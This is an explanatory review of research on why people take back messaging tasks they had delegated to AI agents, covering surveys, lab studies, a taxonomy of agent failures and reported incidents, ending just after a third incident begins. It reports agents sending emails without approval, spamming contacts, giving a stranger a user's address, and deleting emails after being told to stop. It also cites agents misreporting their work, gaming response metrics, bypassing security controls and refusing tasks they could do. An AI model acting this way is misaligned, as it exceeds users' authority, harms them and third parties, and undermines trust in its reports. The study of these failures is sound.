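# Why people take back communication tasks they have delegated to AI

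## What delegating a message and taking it back involve

An AI agent is an AI system that can produce text and take actions, such as sending an email. People use agents to draft, answer and send messages to landlords, colleagues, customers and relatives. Each message goes out in the name of one person, the sender, even if the agent wrote it, and the recipient often can't tell how much of the work the sender did. Delegation means giving an agent some or all of that work. Some people later take part of it back by rewriting a draft, switching off automatic sending, or removing the agent's access to their account. Researchers have studied delegation much more closely than they have studied people taking work back, so most of the evidence on why people do so is indirect.

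### The steps of a message

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US adults about everyday tasks, opens with an invented user called Maya. Her agent drafts a reply to her landlord's email, and she approves it with a tap. She hesitates when the same agent offers to negotiate a pay adjustment with her manager.

The tap covers several separate jobs. Suppose the landlord emails to ask whether a plumber can come on Thursday. The jobs are deciding that the email needs an answer, choosing what to say (yes, but after four o'clock), putting it into words, approving the wording and sending it. If the landlord replies that the plumber can only come at noon, someone has to handle that too.

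An agent can take on any of these six steps without the others. A user who types "tell him Thursday is fine after four" delegates the wording and little else. A user who sets a standing permission, such as "accept any repair visit on a weekday afternoon", delegates the decision and the content, and perhaps the approval. In draft-only mode, by contrast, the agent writes and only the user can send. Many people have this arrangement without choosing it. *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026) describes people who ask chatbots to draft apologies and breakup texts. If they then copy the words into their own phone, they are still sending the messages themselves.

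*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an email agent for organising university seminars that shows the user each step separately. It first proposes a plan (which speakers to contact), then a list of actions (one email to each), then the drafts, and the user can approve or change each of these. In the paper's worked example, an invited professor asks to speak over Zoom. No existing rule covers the request, so the agent stops and asks the organiser. A reply can therefore require a new decision about what to say, and a user who was comfortable delegating the first email may not want to delegate the second.

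### From suggested replies to agents that send

The research field that studies this takes its name from *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020). The paper defines the term as exchanges between people in which software acting for one of them alters, extends or writes messages to reach a goal. The definition excludes talking to Siri or Alexa, because those assistants do not represent another person. It also excludes news feeds and email filters, which sort messages without writing any.

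Two of the dimensions used to describe AI communication systems matter most here. Magnitude is how much the AI changes the message, from correcting a spelling to writing a whole new text. Autonomy is how far the AI can operate without the sender's supervision. A system can be high on one and low on the other. For example, a chatbot may write an entire apology but leave the user to send it, while a scheduling agent may send a two-word confirmation that nobody checks. Users can reduce the magnitude of the AI's part by editing its draft, and reduce its autonomy by switching off automatic sending.

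AI email tools have quickly become more autonomous. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) describes the progression from spell check and autocorrect to Gmail's Smart Reply, which offered three short answers such as "Tuesday works for me!", and then to suggestions of whole sentences. AI sending messages with minimal involvement from the sender was still a forecast then, but it has since come true. Among the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, six business platforms let customers build agents that start work when a new email arrives, with no human involved while the task runs.

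Hancock and colleagues compare the sender of a message to a principal who gives an agent limited authority. With Smart Reply, the sender had very little to take back, because they could pick a suggestion, change it or ignore it. There is more to take back once the agent keeps something between messages, such as access to a mailbox, a standing permission or the power to send.

### The forms of taking back

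The forms below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | What the user does | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | Rewrites some of the words before they go out | Draft later messages as before |
| Discarding a draft | Throws it away, then writes a message alone or stays silent | Draft later messages as before |
| Returning to draft-only mode | Withdraws the power to send | Draft anything, send nothing |
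| Narrowing permissions | Limits what the agent may read, whom it may write to or which actions it may take | Work inside the smaller area |
| Revoking account access | Disconnects the mailbox or messaging account | Write from whatever the user pastes in |
| Giving up the tool | Stops using the agent | Nothing |

Editing and discarding affect a single message, while every other form changes the terms for all later messages. The forms in the middle of the order are not strictly ranked. For example, a user who bars the agent only from writing to her manager has narrowed its permissions, but has taken back less than a user who returns to draft-only mode for everyone.

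Not every product offers every form. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined the permission controls of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action, for everything its permission settings covered. They found no way to turn the prompts off or approve actions in advance. A user of that mode therefore cannot delegate approval and later take it back. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where the agent operates a remote browser, they could not set any permission policy for the browser. Someone who wanted to keep that agent away from one kind of message would have to rely on written instructions or restrict the agent more broadly.

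Pressing a stop button halts the action under way but leaves the delegation in place. The *AI Agent Index* records that 20 of its 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and that users of five of the products cannot easily step in until the agent has finished. No form of taking back a task can retrieve an email that has already been sent.

### Neighbouring ideas

Maya hesitated over the pay negotiation but never handed it over, so she did not take it back. The distinction matters because much of the research on the limits of delegation measures reluctance to start. People may refuse to delegate a task because they imagine it going wrong or because they regard it as theirs. Someone who takes a task back has tried delegating it and knows something about how that went.

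People may take back a delegated task because of algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, define as the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical one that does better. They traced it partly to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. In their first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA applicants later did. One group first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. A second group made the predictions themselves, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide a cash bonus.

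People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, although it forecast better than the human. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who watched both saw the model do better, but people who watched both were still among the least likely to choose it.

Those choices had money at stake, so they are stronger evidence than opinions. They still differ from taking back a message in two ways. First, participants had only seen the model perform before choosing, and had not yet handed the job over to it. Second, the forecasts had right answers, so the experimenters could show that people who dropped the model were worse off as a result. A reply to a landlord has no right answer to check it against. A user who stops delegating after one bad draft may be overreacting, or may have learned something true about the agent. We can't tell which without knowing how often the user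 makes mistakes in the same sort of email.

The idea of automation surprise comes from aviation. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, apply it to cases where a flight crew finds that the automatic systems have done something unexpected or failed to do something expected. The crew is surprised because what it believes the system is doing differs from what the system is actually doing. The risk is greatest when the system acts without having just been instructed to, the user doesn't fully understand how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about its present and future activity. An agent that answers mail overnight can easily meet all three conditions.

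Woods and Sarter also found that crews noticed the gap when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, and seldom from their displays. The email equivalent is a user learning from the landlord's reply what their own agent agreed to.

Surprise and taking a task back can each occur without the other. A user may be baffled by an email the agent sent, find it harmless, and change nothing. Another user may understand that the agent followed its rule when it sent a breezy confirmation to a grieving friend, and still switch off sending the same day. Delegation regret, which is regret that an agent acted without explicit approval even though it did the task well, does not require confusion either. Automation surprise concerns only the user's understanding, but the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a follow-up survey,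 cared about whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

### Some borderline cases

Whether an edit counts as taking back a task depends on what the user did before, so a user who changes something in every draft may not be taking anything back. In the worked example from Long and colleagues, the organiser corrects the date format in his first invitation and adds that his advisor recommended the speaker. The next draft arrives with the dates already in his format. He did some of the agent's work on one email, and his correction prepared the agent to do more on later ones. The same edit would count as taking back if he had been sending such drafts unchanged and had now stopped.

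Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw to send himself a news digest every morning, and then gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. If a user in that position disconnects iMessage and keeps the digest, he is taking back by revoking access, but only partially, since the agent keeps its other job. He never asked the agent to write to those contacts, though, so he is withdrawing access that was wider than any task he had in mind. The episode fits automation surprise well but algorithm aversion badly, because the agent was clearly not the better correspondent.

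Users who leave because of price are also hard to classify. A user who lets a subscription lapse because it costs too much has given up the tool, which is the strongest form in the table, but this doesn't show whether the messages were any good, so that user shouldn't be counted among those an agent disappointed. Someone who tells the agent to leave her sister's emails alone because she enjoys writing them has taken back less, but her decision reveals more about why people take back communication tasks, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

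### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory studies can record people's reactions immediately after they delegate a task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw in sessions of about 45 minutes. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor. The agent took real actions, but with invented documents and a test email account. Immediately afterwards, the students rated how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted to approve its actions. A session of that length can show that a student wanted more control, but not whether the student would have changed any settings the following week.

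Scenario surveys cover a much wider range of tasks. Wheeler and colleagues had 289 adults each rate nine tasks from a set of 45, including tasks that some respondents had never done. The central question was how much of a task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Their answers are stated preferences about an imagined arrangement. Each task received fewer than 60 answers on average, so comparisons between individual tasks are weak.

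Firsthand reports from users help show what can go wrong with an agent, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities, several of them devoted to coding. They identified 4,367 posts that described an agent departing from what its user expected of a delegated task. They then surveyed 73 experienced users. Only 36 described a specific failure when asked to recall one without help, but participants recognised many more when shown written scenarios. Of the participants who rated excessive positivity from an agent, 81% had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the 23 kinds of failure in the study, neither the number of unprompted mentions nor the number of Reddit reports tracked how many participants had experienced each kind. A person who quietly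 rewrites an agent's stiff email, for example, has little reason to post about it.

The great advantage of usage logs is that they record behaviour. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. An overall share like this can rise even while many individuals stop delegating. Logs also don't record why people stop. A disconnected mailbox looks the same in a log whether the agent offended a client or its user changed jobs.

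A single incident such as Boyd's shows that something can happen, and often how. We can't tell from it how many other people connected the same agent to the same kind of account without trouble, and reporters have a strong incentive to choose dramatic cases.

No published study appears to follow people over time as they take back messages they had delegated. The effects on personal relationships are also unmeasured. Karthik Sarma, a health AI scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Haupt that the field does not yet have the science. The closest study is by Long and colleagues, who had ten people use their seminar agent in simulation on two consecutive days. Participants' stated comfort with letting the agent both draft and send rose from about 3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, so the study tracked delegation as it grew. Two organisers then used the agent for real events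 in three deployments lasting 4 to 12 days. They approved every action themselves, so they had no delegated approval to take back.

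## How willing people are to delegate messages, and what they do after a failure

Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted AI to do more of the work in communication than in most other areas of life. Of the nine areas in their survey, communication ranked second, with a mean of 2.37 on a scale from 0 (none of the work) to 4 (the entire amount). Only travel scored higher, at 2.40. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 25.3% of their answers about communication, the highest share for any area, compared with 15.0% across the whole survey. Mental health and emotional support came last, with a mean of 1.51, and 31.8% of the answers there were "none".

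### What counted as communication

The list of tasks makes the result less surprising. Communication covered five tasks: drafting messages, emails or chat replies; translating; summarising meetings and long conversations; scheduling appointments; and dealing with customer service. Only drafting clearly produces words that a friend or colleague will read as the sender's own. Users often keep summaries to themselves, and few people mind whether a customer service department thinks they wrote their own complaint. None of the five tasks was sending a personal message, such as a condolence note.

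The survey put some of the messages that people might most want to write themselves under a separate heading, workplace support. These included performance reviews and pay requests, which are close to the negotiation that made Maya hesitate. Workplace support had a mean of 1.96, and 11.1% of answers there were "the entire amount". That average also covers expense claims and security monitoring, so it is weak evidence about pay requests in particular. The survey has too few answers per task to split the 2.37 into separate figures for drafting and scheduling.

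Respondents were asked about an agent that could do the whole task, but trust still made a large difference to how much automation they wanted. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation, after adjusting for the other factors the researchers measured. Respondents who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it.

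How much a task affected the wellbeing of people they cared about made no detectable difference. This estimate is an average over all nine areas. The same result would be surprising for messages, but the researchers did not test whether communication was an exception.

People who had used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more automation of it than people who had not. The question was whether they had ever used AI for the task, so this group could include people who had tried it and given it up. If many of them had been disappointed, the figure should have been lower, but enthusiasts are more likely to have tried AI in the first place, which could have raised it.

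Respondents who wanted any automation then described how the agent should do the task. One wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues infer from answers like this that people prefer "bounded autonomy", where the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the consequential decisions. Their count supports this only weakly, because just 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. 48.0% asked the agent to carry out the task itself, and for appointment scheduling the share was 76.8%.

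Still, the 8.8% probably understates how many people want to approve what the agent does. The researchers asked an open question about how the agent should perform the task, so people who assumed it would check with them before booking had no reason to mention it. People who wanted no automation at all weren't asked. The survey therefore shows that some people want the final say over a commitment, but it doesn't establish how many.

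These findings are all stated preferences, from a group already well disposed to AI. Every respondent had used it before, and 61.9% had a positive or very positive attitude to it. People may also be poor judges of what they will want, as a study of email drafting concluded (*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 2026).

### What people did when they had the choice

For *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a web application for managing posts and user accounts, and logged what 73 undergraduates did in it. All the students did the same 16 tasks, such as editing a post, deleting a user or creating a new role, in the same order. One group of 23 had only the ordinary buttons and forms. A group of 25 also had a chat assistant that could carry out the operations for them, and they could use it or ignore it. The other 25 had the same assistant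 and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

The logs show little sign that students were more willing to delegate harmless operations, such as looking up a record, than ones where a mistake could destroy data, although the researchers had expected this. Students with the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 chat messages per task both when looking up a record and when deleting one, 0.35 when creating one, and 0.25 when updating one. The differences were not statistically significant.

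The students themselves differed far more. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Even in the group told to rely on it, some students rarely or never used it.

Dizon and colleagues rightly call their result on risk inconclusive. They counted chat messages, so a student who got a deletion done with one request scored lower than a student who had to ask three times. The count therefore mixes willingness to delegate with difficulty in delegating. It also doesn't capture how closely a student might check the result after handing over a deletion.

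None of the 16 tasks involved writing a message to a particular person, either. The closest was creating a post on an experimental site. A student who deleted the wrong user there presumably hurt nobody, but a badly judged email to a manager would be read by a real person.

Wheeler and colleagues found large differences between kinds of task, while Dizon and colleagues found large differences between people. Both findings can be true because the survey ranged from keeping a journal to booking flights, while the 16 operations in the experiment were all variations on editing a database. If the differences between people also hold for email, some users will let an agent send almost anything and others almost nothing, so no single default will suit both.

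The experiment also suggests that students who stopped using the assistant would have lost some convenience but hardly any time. Students told to rely on it clicked about 5.7 times per task, compared with 10.0 for those without it, but they were not measurably faster, at about 47 seconds per task compared with 48. People may have more to lose by taking back long emails, because writing one takes more effort than filling in a form.

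### The failures that users report

Mittal and colleagues, starting from the Reddit posts, studied what people do after an agent fails, which neither of the other studies examined. They count a departure from the user's expectations as a failure even if the task succeeded, so an agent that sends an excellent email its user wanted to read first has failed. They exclude problems caused simply by a lack of ability, such as a clumsy email from an agent that writes poorly.

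One researcher read posts from each of the eight communities until they had found 15 per community that described a failure. The team sorted these 120 posts into categories, then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, which added six. The final scheme has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups, and the team named it MANDATE after the groups.

A language model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 95 posts. About 95% of the failures it flagged matched theirs, but it found only about 66% of the failures they had identified, so the true number in the collection is probably higher.

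The table gives each group's share of those failures. The email examples are illustrations, because about three quarters of the posts that described a failure came from three coding communities.

| Group | Share of reported failures | How it might look in email |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent reworks one reply for twenty minutes and never finishes it |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user asks it to copy in a colleague, and it leaves her out |
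| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports sending a reply that is still in the drafts folder |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It sends a draft that the user wanted to read first |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It accepts every criticism of its draft, including mistaken ones |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It gives one client another client's details |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It marks a complaint as resolved to improve its response times |

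Two kinds of failure in the autonomy group concern whether the agent asked for approval. The agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking in 4.2% of the reported failures, more than three times the 1.2% in which it asked when it should have proceeded.

That ratio is weak evidence for adding more approval prompts, because the number of Reddit reports is a poor guide to how often a failure happens. Needless asking may also go unreported because it matters less. In the survey that followed, participants rated it as one of the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5. A user who can click "allow" and forget a tiresome prompt has less reason to post about it than a user whose agent has just accepted a job offer for her.

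A few of the cases involve messages. One Reddit user described an agent that claimed it could not email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. In a scenario the researchers wrote from such reports, an agent twice tells its user that it can read a calendar but not create events. A few messages later, without explanation, it creates the event and sends the invitation. The agent did what its user had asked, but it left the user unsure what it could do, which makes it hard to decide what to delegate next time.

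### Serious failures and noticeable ones

Mittal and colleagues ran their survey in July and August 2026. Each of the 73 participants read about five of the 23 kinds of failure, each with a short scenario. For each one, they said whether it had happened to them, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards. This produced 365 sets of ratings, with 14 to 17 for each kind of failure.

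Participants tended to think that more serious kinds of failure were harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Acting without asking was among the failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice.

This has at least two possible explanations. Failures that nobody spots may do more damage because nobody stops them, or people may rate hidden trouble as more serious because it alarms them more. The ratings can't separate these explanations, and almost half of the ratings came from people who were imagining the failure. Either way, a user who judges an agent by the faults she can see may be judging it by the less important ones. If she takes a task back because of stiff phrasing, the agent's unapproved promises may have played no part in her decision.

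Visibility also affects who counts as having experienced a failure. Failures that participants rated as easier to notice tended to be the ones more of them had experienced. For example, 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to them despite the evidence, but only 1 of 14 had experienced an exposure of information. Users see when an agent gives in, but they may never find out that it disclosed a client's address to a stranger.

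### How users repair the arrangement

The participants also described what they did, or would do, after a failure. Mittal and colleagues sorted the longer-term changes into new instructions, changed permissions, more checking, and a mix of other changes. New instructions were the most common, at 36%. After failures of autonomy, people tended to change what the agent could access or do without asking. After an agent had misreported its work or gamed a test, they tended to check its output by hand.

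After an email agent fails, the user might give it an instruction such as "never promise a date without asking me", remove its permission to send, or start reading each draft before it goes out. The instruction leaves the agent with the same steps as before. With the other two changes, the user takes back a step the agent used to do, either sending the email or approving it.

A participant can therefore truthfully say they would delegate again even though they have taken something back, and a survey that recorded only willingness to delegate would miss what they took back. One participant discarded everything the agent had changed, redid the job by hand, and has since always checked the agent's changes directly instead of relying on its summary. Another stopped an agent that kept enlarging a task, and now requires approval before it expands the work. They rated these failures as "slightly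 serious" and "not at all serious", and both said they were likely to delegate similar tasks again.

New instructions take little effort to give, which may be why people favour them, but they work only if the agent follows them. Ignoring an explicit instruction accounted for 13.0% of the reported failures, making it the second most common kind after running on without progress. Adherence may be improving, as the share of reports in the wider adherence group, which includes ignored instructions, fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026.

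Checking an AI agent's work can catch errors even when the agent ignores instructions, but it takes time. One Reddit user complained that supervising the agent made the work take several times longer than doing it alone. Someone in that position has a good reason to take the whole job back, even if the checks catch every error.

People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing permissions, while those who had experienced one were more likely to rewrite their instructions or check more. Mittal and colleagues regard the experienced users as more pragmatic. That may be right, but permissions can be hard to change, and the experienced users may have settled for what their product allowed.

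### Does experience make people tolerant?

Survey participants who had experienced the failure they were rating considered it 0.60 points less serious on the five-point scale, and 0.48 points easier to notice, than those who found it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate similar tasks afterwards, by 0.87 points. The statistical model allowed for some participants being more willing in general, so that alone does not explain the gap. Mittal and colleagues connect the finding to earlier research on risky choices, in which people gave more weight to a risk they had read about than to the same risk when they had experienced it themselves.

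The evidence doesn't support the idea that experience makes people tolerant, or that users who object to an agent's actions will get used to them. The main reason is that the study left out people who seldom use agents. The researchers recruited people who used and delegated to agents often, because they needed participants who understood the failures. The average delegation frequency was 4.59 out of 5, where 5 meant many times a day.

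Suppose 100 people let an agent send their email, and each finds that it has sent something they would have stopped. Forty disconnect it for good and sixty keep using it. Among people who have had such a failure, a survey of frequent delegators a year later will reach only those like the sixty, who will accurately report that it did not put them off. The survey will also reach delegators who have not had a failure, including some who would quit if they did and who say they would be unwilling to continue. The loss of the most discouraged people from the first group alone could make that group appear more willing to delegate, even if a failure never made anyone more tolerant.

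The two groups also answered different questions. Participants with experience recalled the most recent time the failure had happened to them and said how likely they were to delegate afterwards. The others rated the written scenario and said how likely they would be to delegate. The scenarios came from Reddit posts, and people tend to post about unusual or infuriating incidents, so a participant's most recent failure of the same kind may well have been milder. The experienced group may therefore have given lower ratings to smaller failures. The comparison is also between what one group remembered and what the other predicted.

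In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it. Those experiments have the clear advantage that participants were randomly assigned to see the mistakes. But unlike Mittal's participants, they could not instruct the algorithm to do better. A visible error may drive people away much less when they can correct it, though neither study tested this.

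Even frequent users thought they would be unlikely to delegate similar tasks after an agent bypassed a security control. Their average likelihood rating was 2.14 out of 5, close to "slightly unlikely" and well below the ratings for other failures. Most of them had not experienced this failure, so the ratings are largely predictions. The survey does establish that people who keep using agents heavily could often work around the failures they noticed, which is a narrower finding than that users tolerate failure. This is only partly encouraging for agents that send messages, because a user can't discard a bad message before anyone else sees it once the agent has sent it, as a programmer can with bad code.

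### Looking for the people who stopped

To test whether failures drive people away, researchers need to find the people who left. Research on technology use calls leaving "discontinuance", which *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) defines as stopping, suspending or reducing the use of something after adopting it. There seem to be no published figures on discontinuance for agents that send messages. The nearest data concern AI writing or chatbots in general.

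National polling shows no sign that people are giving up AI writing in large numbers. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, and the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. These are net changes, so they can hide people who stopped. The share of non-users would fall by the same nine points if 14 people in every 100 started and 5 stopped. Writing with AI also includes essays and reports, and in most cases the AI can't send anything itself.

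TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* points in the opposite direction, reporting a survey in which heavy daily use of AI fell by 31% in a year. In the same survey, 24% of respondents were concerned about AI misrepresenting their voice or personality, for instance in emails. This doesn't necessarily contradict YouGov, because the survey covers AI use of every kind, and heavy daily use can fall while the number of occasional users grows. YouGov's figures are the better guide to AI use for writing. The 24% figure doesn't show that anyone stopped using AI for email because of this concern.

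In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates who donated their ChatGPT histories, covering December 2022 to January 2024. They modelled how students' habits related to whether they returned the following week or stopped. Students who kept revising their prompts, showed frustration or had to ask for clarification were more likely to stop using ChatGPT. Those who used it for well-defined jobs, including job-application material, were more likely to continue.

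The strongest predictor of increased use was an apology from ChatGPT. Ammari and colleagues think that students found it rewarding to have a breakdown acknowledged and fixed. Another possible explanation is that an apology usually follows a complaint, and a student who bothers to complain probably intends to carry on. The study can't show which is right, because it had only 36 students and its models are now years out of date. Both explanations fit Mittal's survey, where people stayed with agents whose failures they could repair, though judging by the logs, people may leave when the repairs become too much work. But only the student sees a chatbot's mistake, whereas a client may have already read an agent's mistaken email, and an apology to the user doesn't fix that.

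People may also stay away from AI for reasons unrelated to any failure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group of participants stopped using AI for a time. Over the two weeks after the break ended, those who shared their ChatGPT records spent an average of about 68 fewer minutes on it than they had before, with a margin of error of 43 minutes. Someone who disconnects an email agent after one bad message might likewise stay away out of habit, even long after the fault is fixed.

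A company that holds the usage records can measure abandonment fairly easily. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) followed Microsoft engineers who had access to a new coding agent, and counted them as retained if they used it on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with their first use. This threshold was meant to separate those who "tried and stayed" from those who "tried and abandoned". The same rule would work badly for email, because a user who lets an agent draft messages every day but no longer lets it send them would count as retained. To detect that change, a provider would have to record when each user switched off automatic sending, and for which recipients.

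## Messages sent without the user's authority

When an agent sends an email that its user never approved, the user has an obvious reason to stop letting it send email, even if the email was good. Pochampally and colleagues coined the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user's only objection is that the agent didn't ask.

One way to recognise delegation regret is to ask whether the user would have been content if the agent had shown her the same email and waited for her to approve it. If so, she wanted to make the decision herself, and neither better writing nor a clearer explanation afterwards would have helped.

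### The student study

The 20 students came from a pool of 64 who had answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They did the five tasks in the same order. After each task, they gave seven ratings from 1 to 5 and wrote down the most confusing or risky aspect of the task. The table gives the most relevant mean ratings. "Wish for approval" is how much the student wanted the agent to ask before acting.

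| Task | Stakes, as the researchers set them | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Emailing a professor for clarification | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

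OpenClaw sent the email to the professor without showing it to the student first. For this task, the wish for approval was significantly higher than for each of the other four, and trust was significantly lower than for all of them except schedule planning.

All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused because they might have wanted it to "include or exclude some particular context". Another wrote that the agent "did a good job with the information provided" but that sending without a check was risky.

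The unanimous objection is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers asked for the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, and even a student with no serious complaint had to name something. Fifteen of the 20 students had also listed security and unintended actions as concerns before using OpenClaw. The approval rating is better evidence, because a student who didn't mind could have chosen 1.

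None of the seven ratings measured regret directly. Pochampally and colleagues inferred it from students who rated the work as successful but wrote that they were uncomfortable with the agent acting alone. The ratings are stated preferences, though the students had just watched the agent work.

No student in the study took back a task, because the sessions gave them no opportunity to. When the researchers asked about future use, no student ruled it out. Nine said they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks. If the students had been able to change the agent's settings, they would probably have stopped it from sending messages and left its other permissions in place.

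### Why the email stood out

Pochampally and colleagues argue that the students reacted to the email as they did because it both reached another person and couldn't be unsent. They rule out bad work as the cause because the students found the email acceptable. They also rule out high stakes alone, because the submission check had higher stakes but students wanted approval for it least.

The email was only partly acceptable. Its success rating of 3.70 was the lowest of the five tasks, well below the 4.30 for the schedule, and students also found the agent least useful on this task. Some may have wanted to approve the email so they could improve it.

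Still, poor quality can't be the whole explanation. The reported means and standard deviations imply that 16 of the 20 students gave the wish for approval the maximum rating, and that at least four of them also rated the email's success at 4 or 5. These four or more students fit the definition of delegation regret well. Students may also have rated the email's success lower because they disliked how it was sent, in which case the low score was partly a result of the regret.

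The argument about stakes is weaker. In the submission check, the agent only named a file as the likely final version, which the student could open and check. The high stakes came from submitting the assignment, which the agent didn't do. The result shows that students will accept advice on an important matter without first being asked for permission, which is unsurprising, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted if the agent had submitted the assignment.

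This leaves the simpler explanation that people want to approve actions but don't need to approve advice. The email was the only task in which the agent acted outside the study computer, and the only one in which it addressed another person in the student's name.

The schedule task counts against this simpler explanation. Besides answering in the chat, the agent saved a schedule file in the student's folder without announcing it. Eight of the 20 students said this surprised them, but the wish for approval stayed at 2.55. An unannounced action that was private and easy to undo therefore didn't produce the same demand for control, though the comparison can't show which of those two qualities mattered.

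Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause and call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately. For example, the agent might permanently delete a file only the user can see in one condition, and post a removable comment on a shared document in another. Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest reading is that sending an email combines several features that make people want to be asked first.

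The design limits the result in two other ways. The email always came second, so students may have been reacting partly to the shock of discovering what the agent could do. The professor's address was also a test account. Pochampally and colleagues argue that students who objected even to a harmless email would object more strongly to a real one. That is plausible for a first email, but a single session can't show whether students would still object after a month of good ones.

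### What "send it" authorises

The student who had asked for the email to be sent is hard to classify under the definition of delegation regret. If explicit approval means permission to send, the student had given it, but they had not approved the text, which didn't exist yet. An instruction to send a message can cover its wording, recipient and timing, but users have often decided only one of these when they give it.

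Careful readers can disagree about how much information an instruction allows an agent to send. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents stay within what users have asked for. In one test, a user asked the agent to send the performance dates from their show records to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator judged that these additions went beyond the instruction to send the dates, while the AI model that scored the tests treated them as helpful context.

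Users may send a message that doesn't match their instruction even when they have the final text in front of them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people, some of whom received a letter that an AI assistant had altered. The instruction was to cancel, but the assistant relied on its earlier exchanges with the user and wrote a letter asking for a suspension. Of the people who received the altered letter, 75.0% sent it. Many of them may have decided by then that a suspension was acceptable, in which case the letter matched what they wanted. But 11 of those who sent it said that their final intention was still to cancel, so they had not, in any useful sense, authorised the request they sent.

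In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, put Meta's agent Muse in charge of selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that without Robb's knowledge, the agent agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer turned up late at night.

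An instruction to sell a keyboard arguably includes permission to share an address eventually, because a buyer who is collecting it needs to know where to go. It is much harder to read the instruction as permission to give the address to a stranger before Robb knew there was a deal. The message "Yep, I'm here!" would have been fine if Robb had been at the door.

Permission can also expire. Zhang and colleagues list expired instructions among the ordinary pressures that lead agents to exceed their authority. "Tell anyone who asks that I'm free on Friday" may be correct on Monday but wrong by Wednesday, and the user may forget having said it. She could avoid this by approving the words, recipient and time of every message, but then she would be doing much of the work she had delegated. Any standing permission leaves some of these details undecided, and some users will realize what they wanted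 only when the agent does something else.

### Three reported incidents

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

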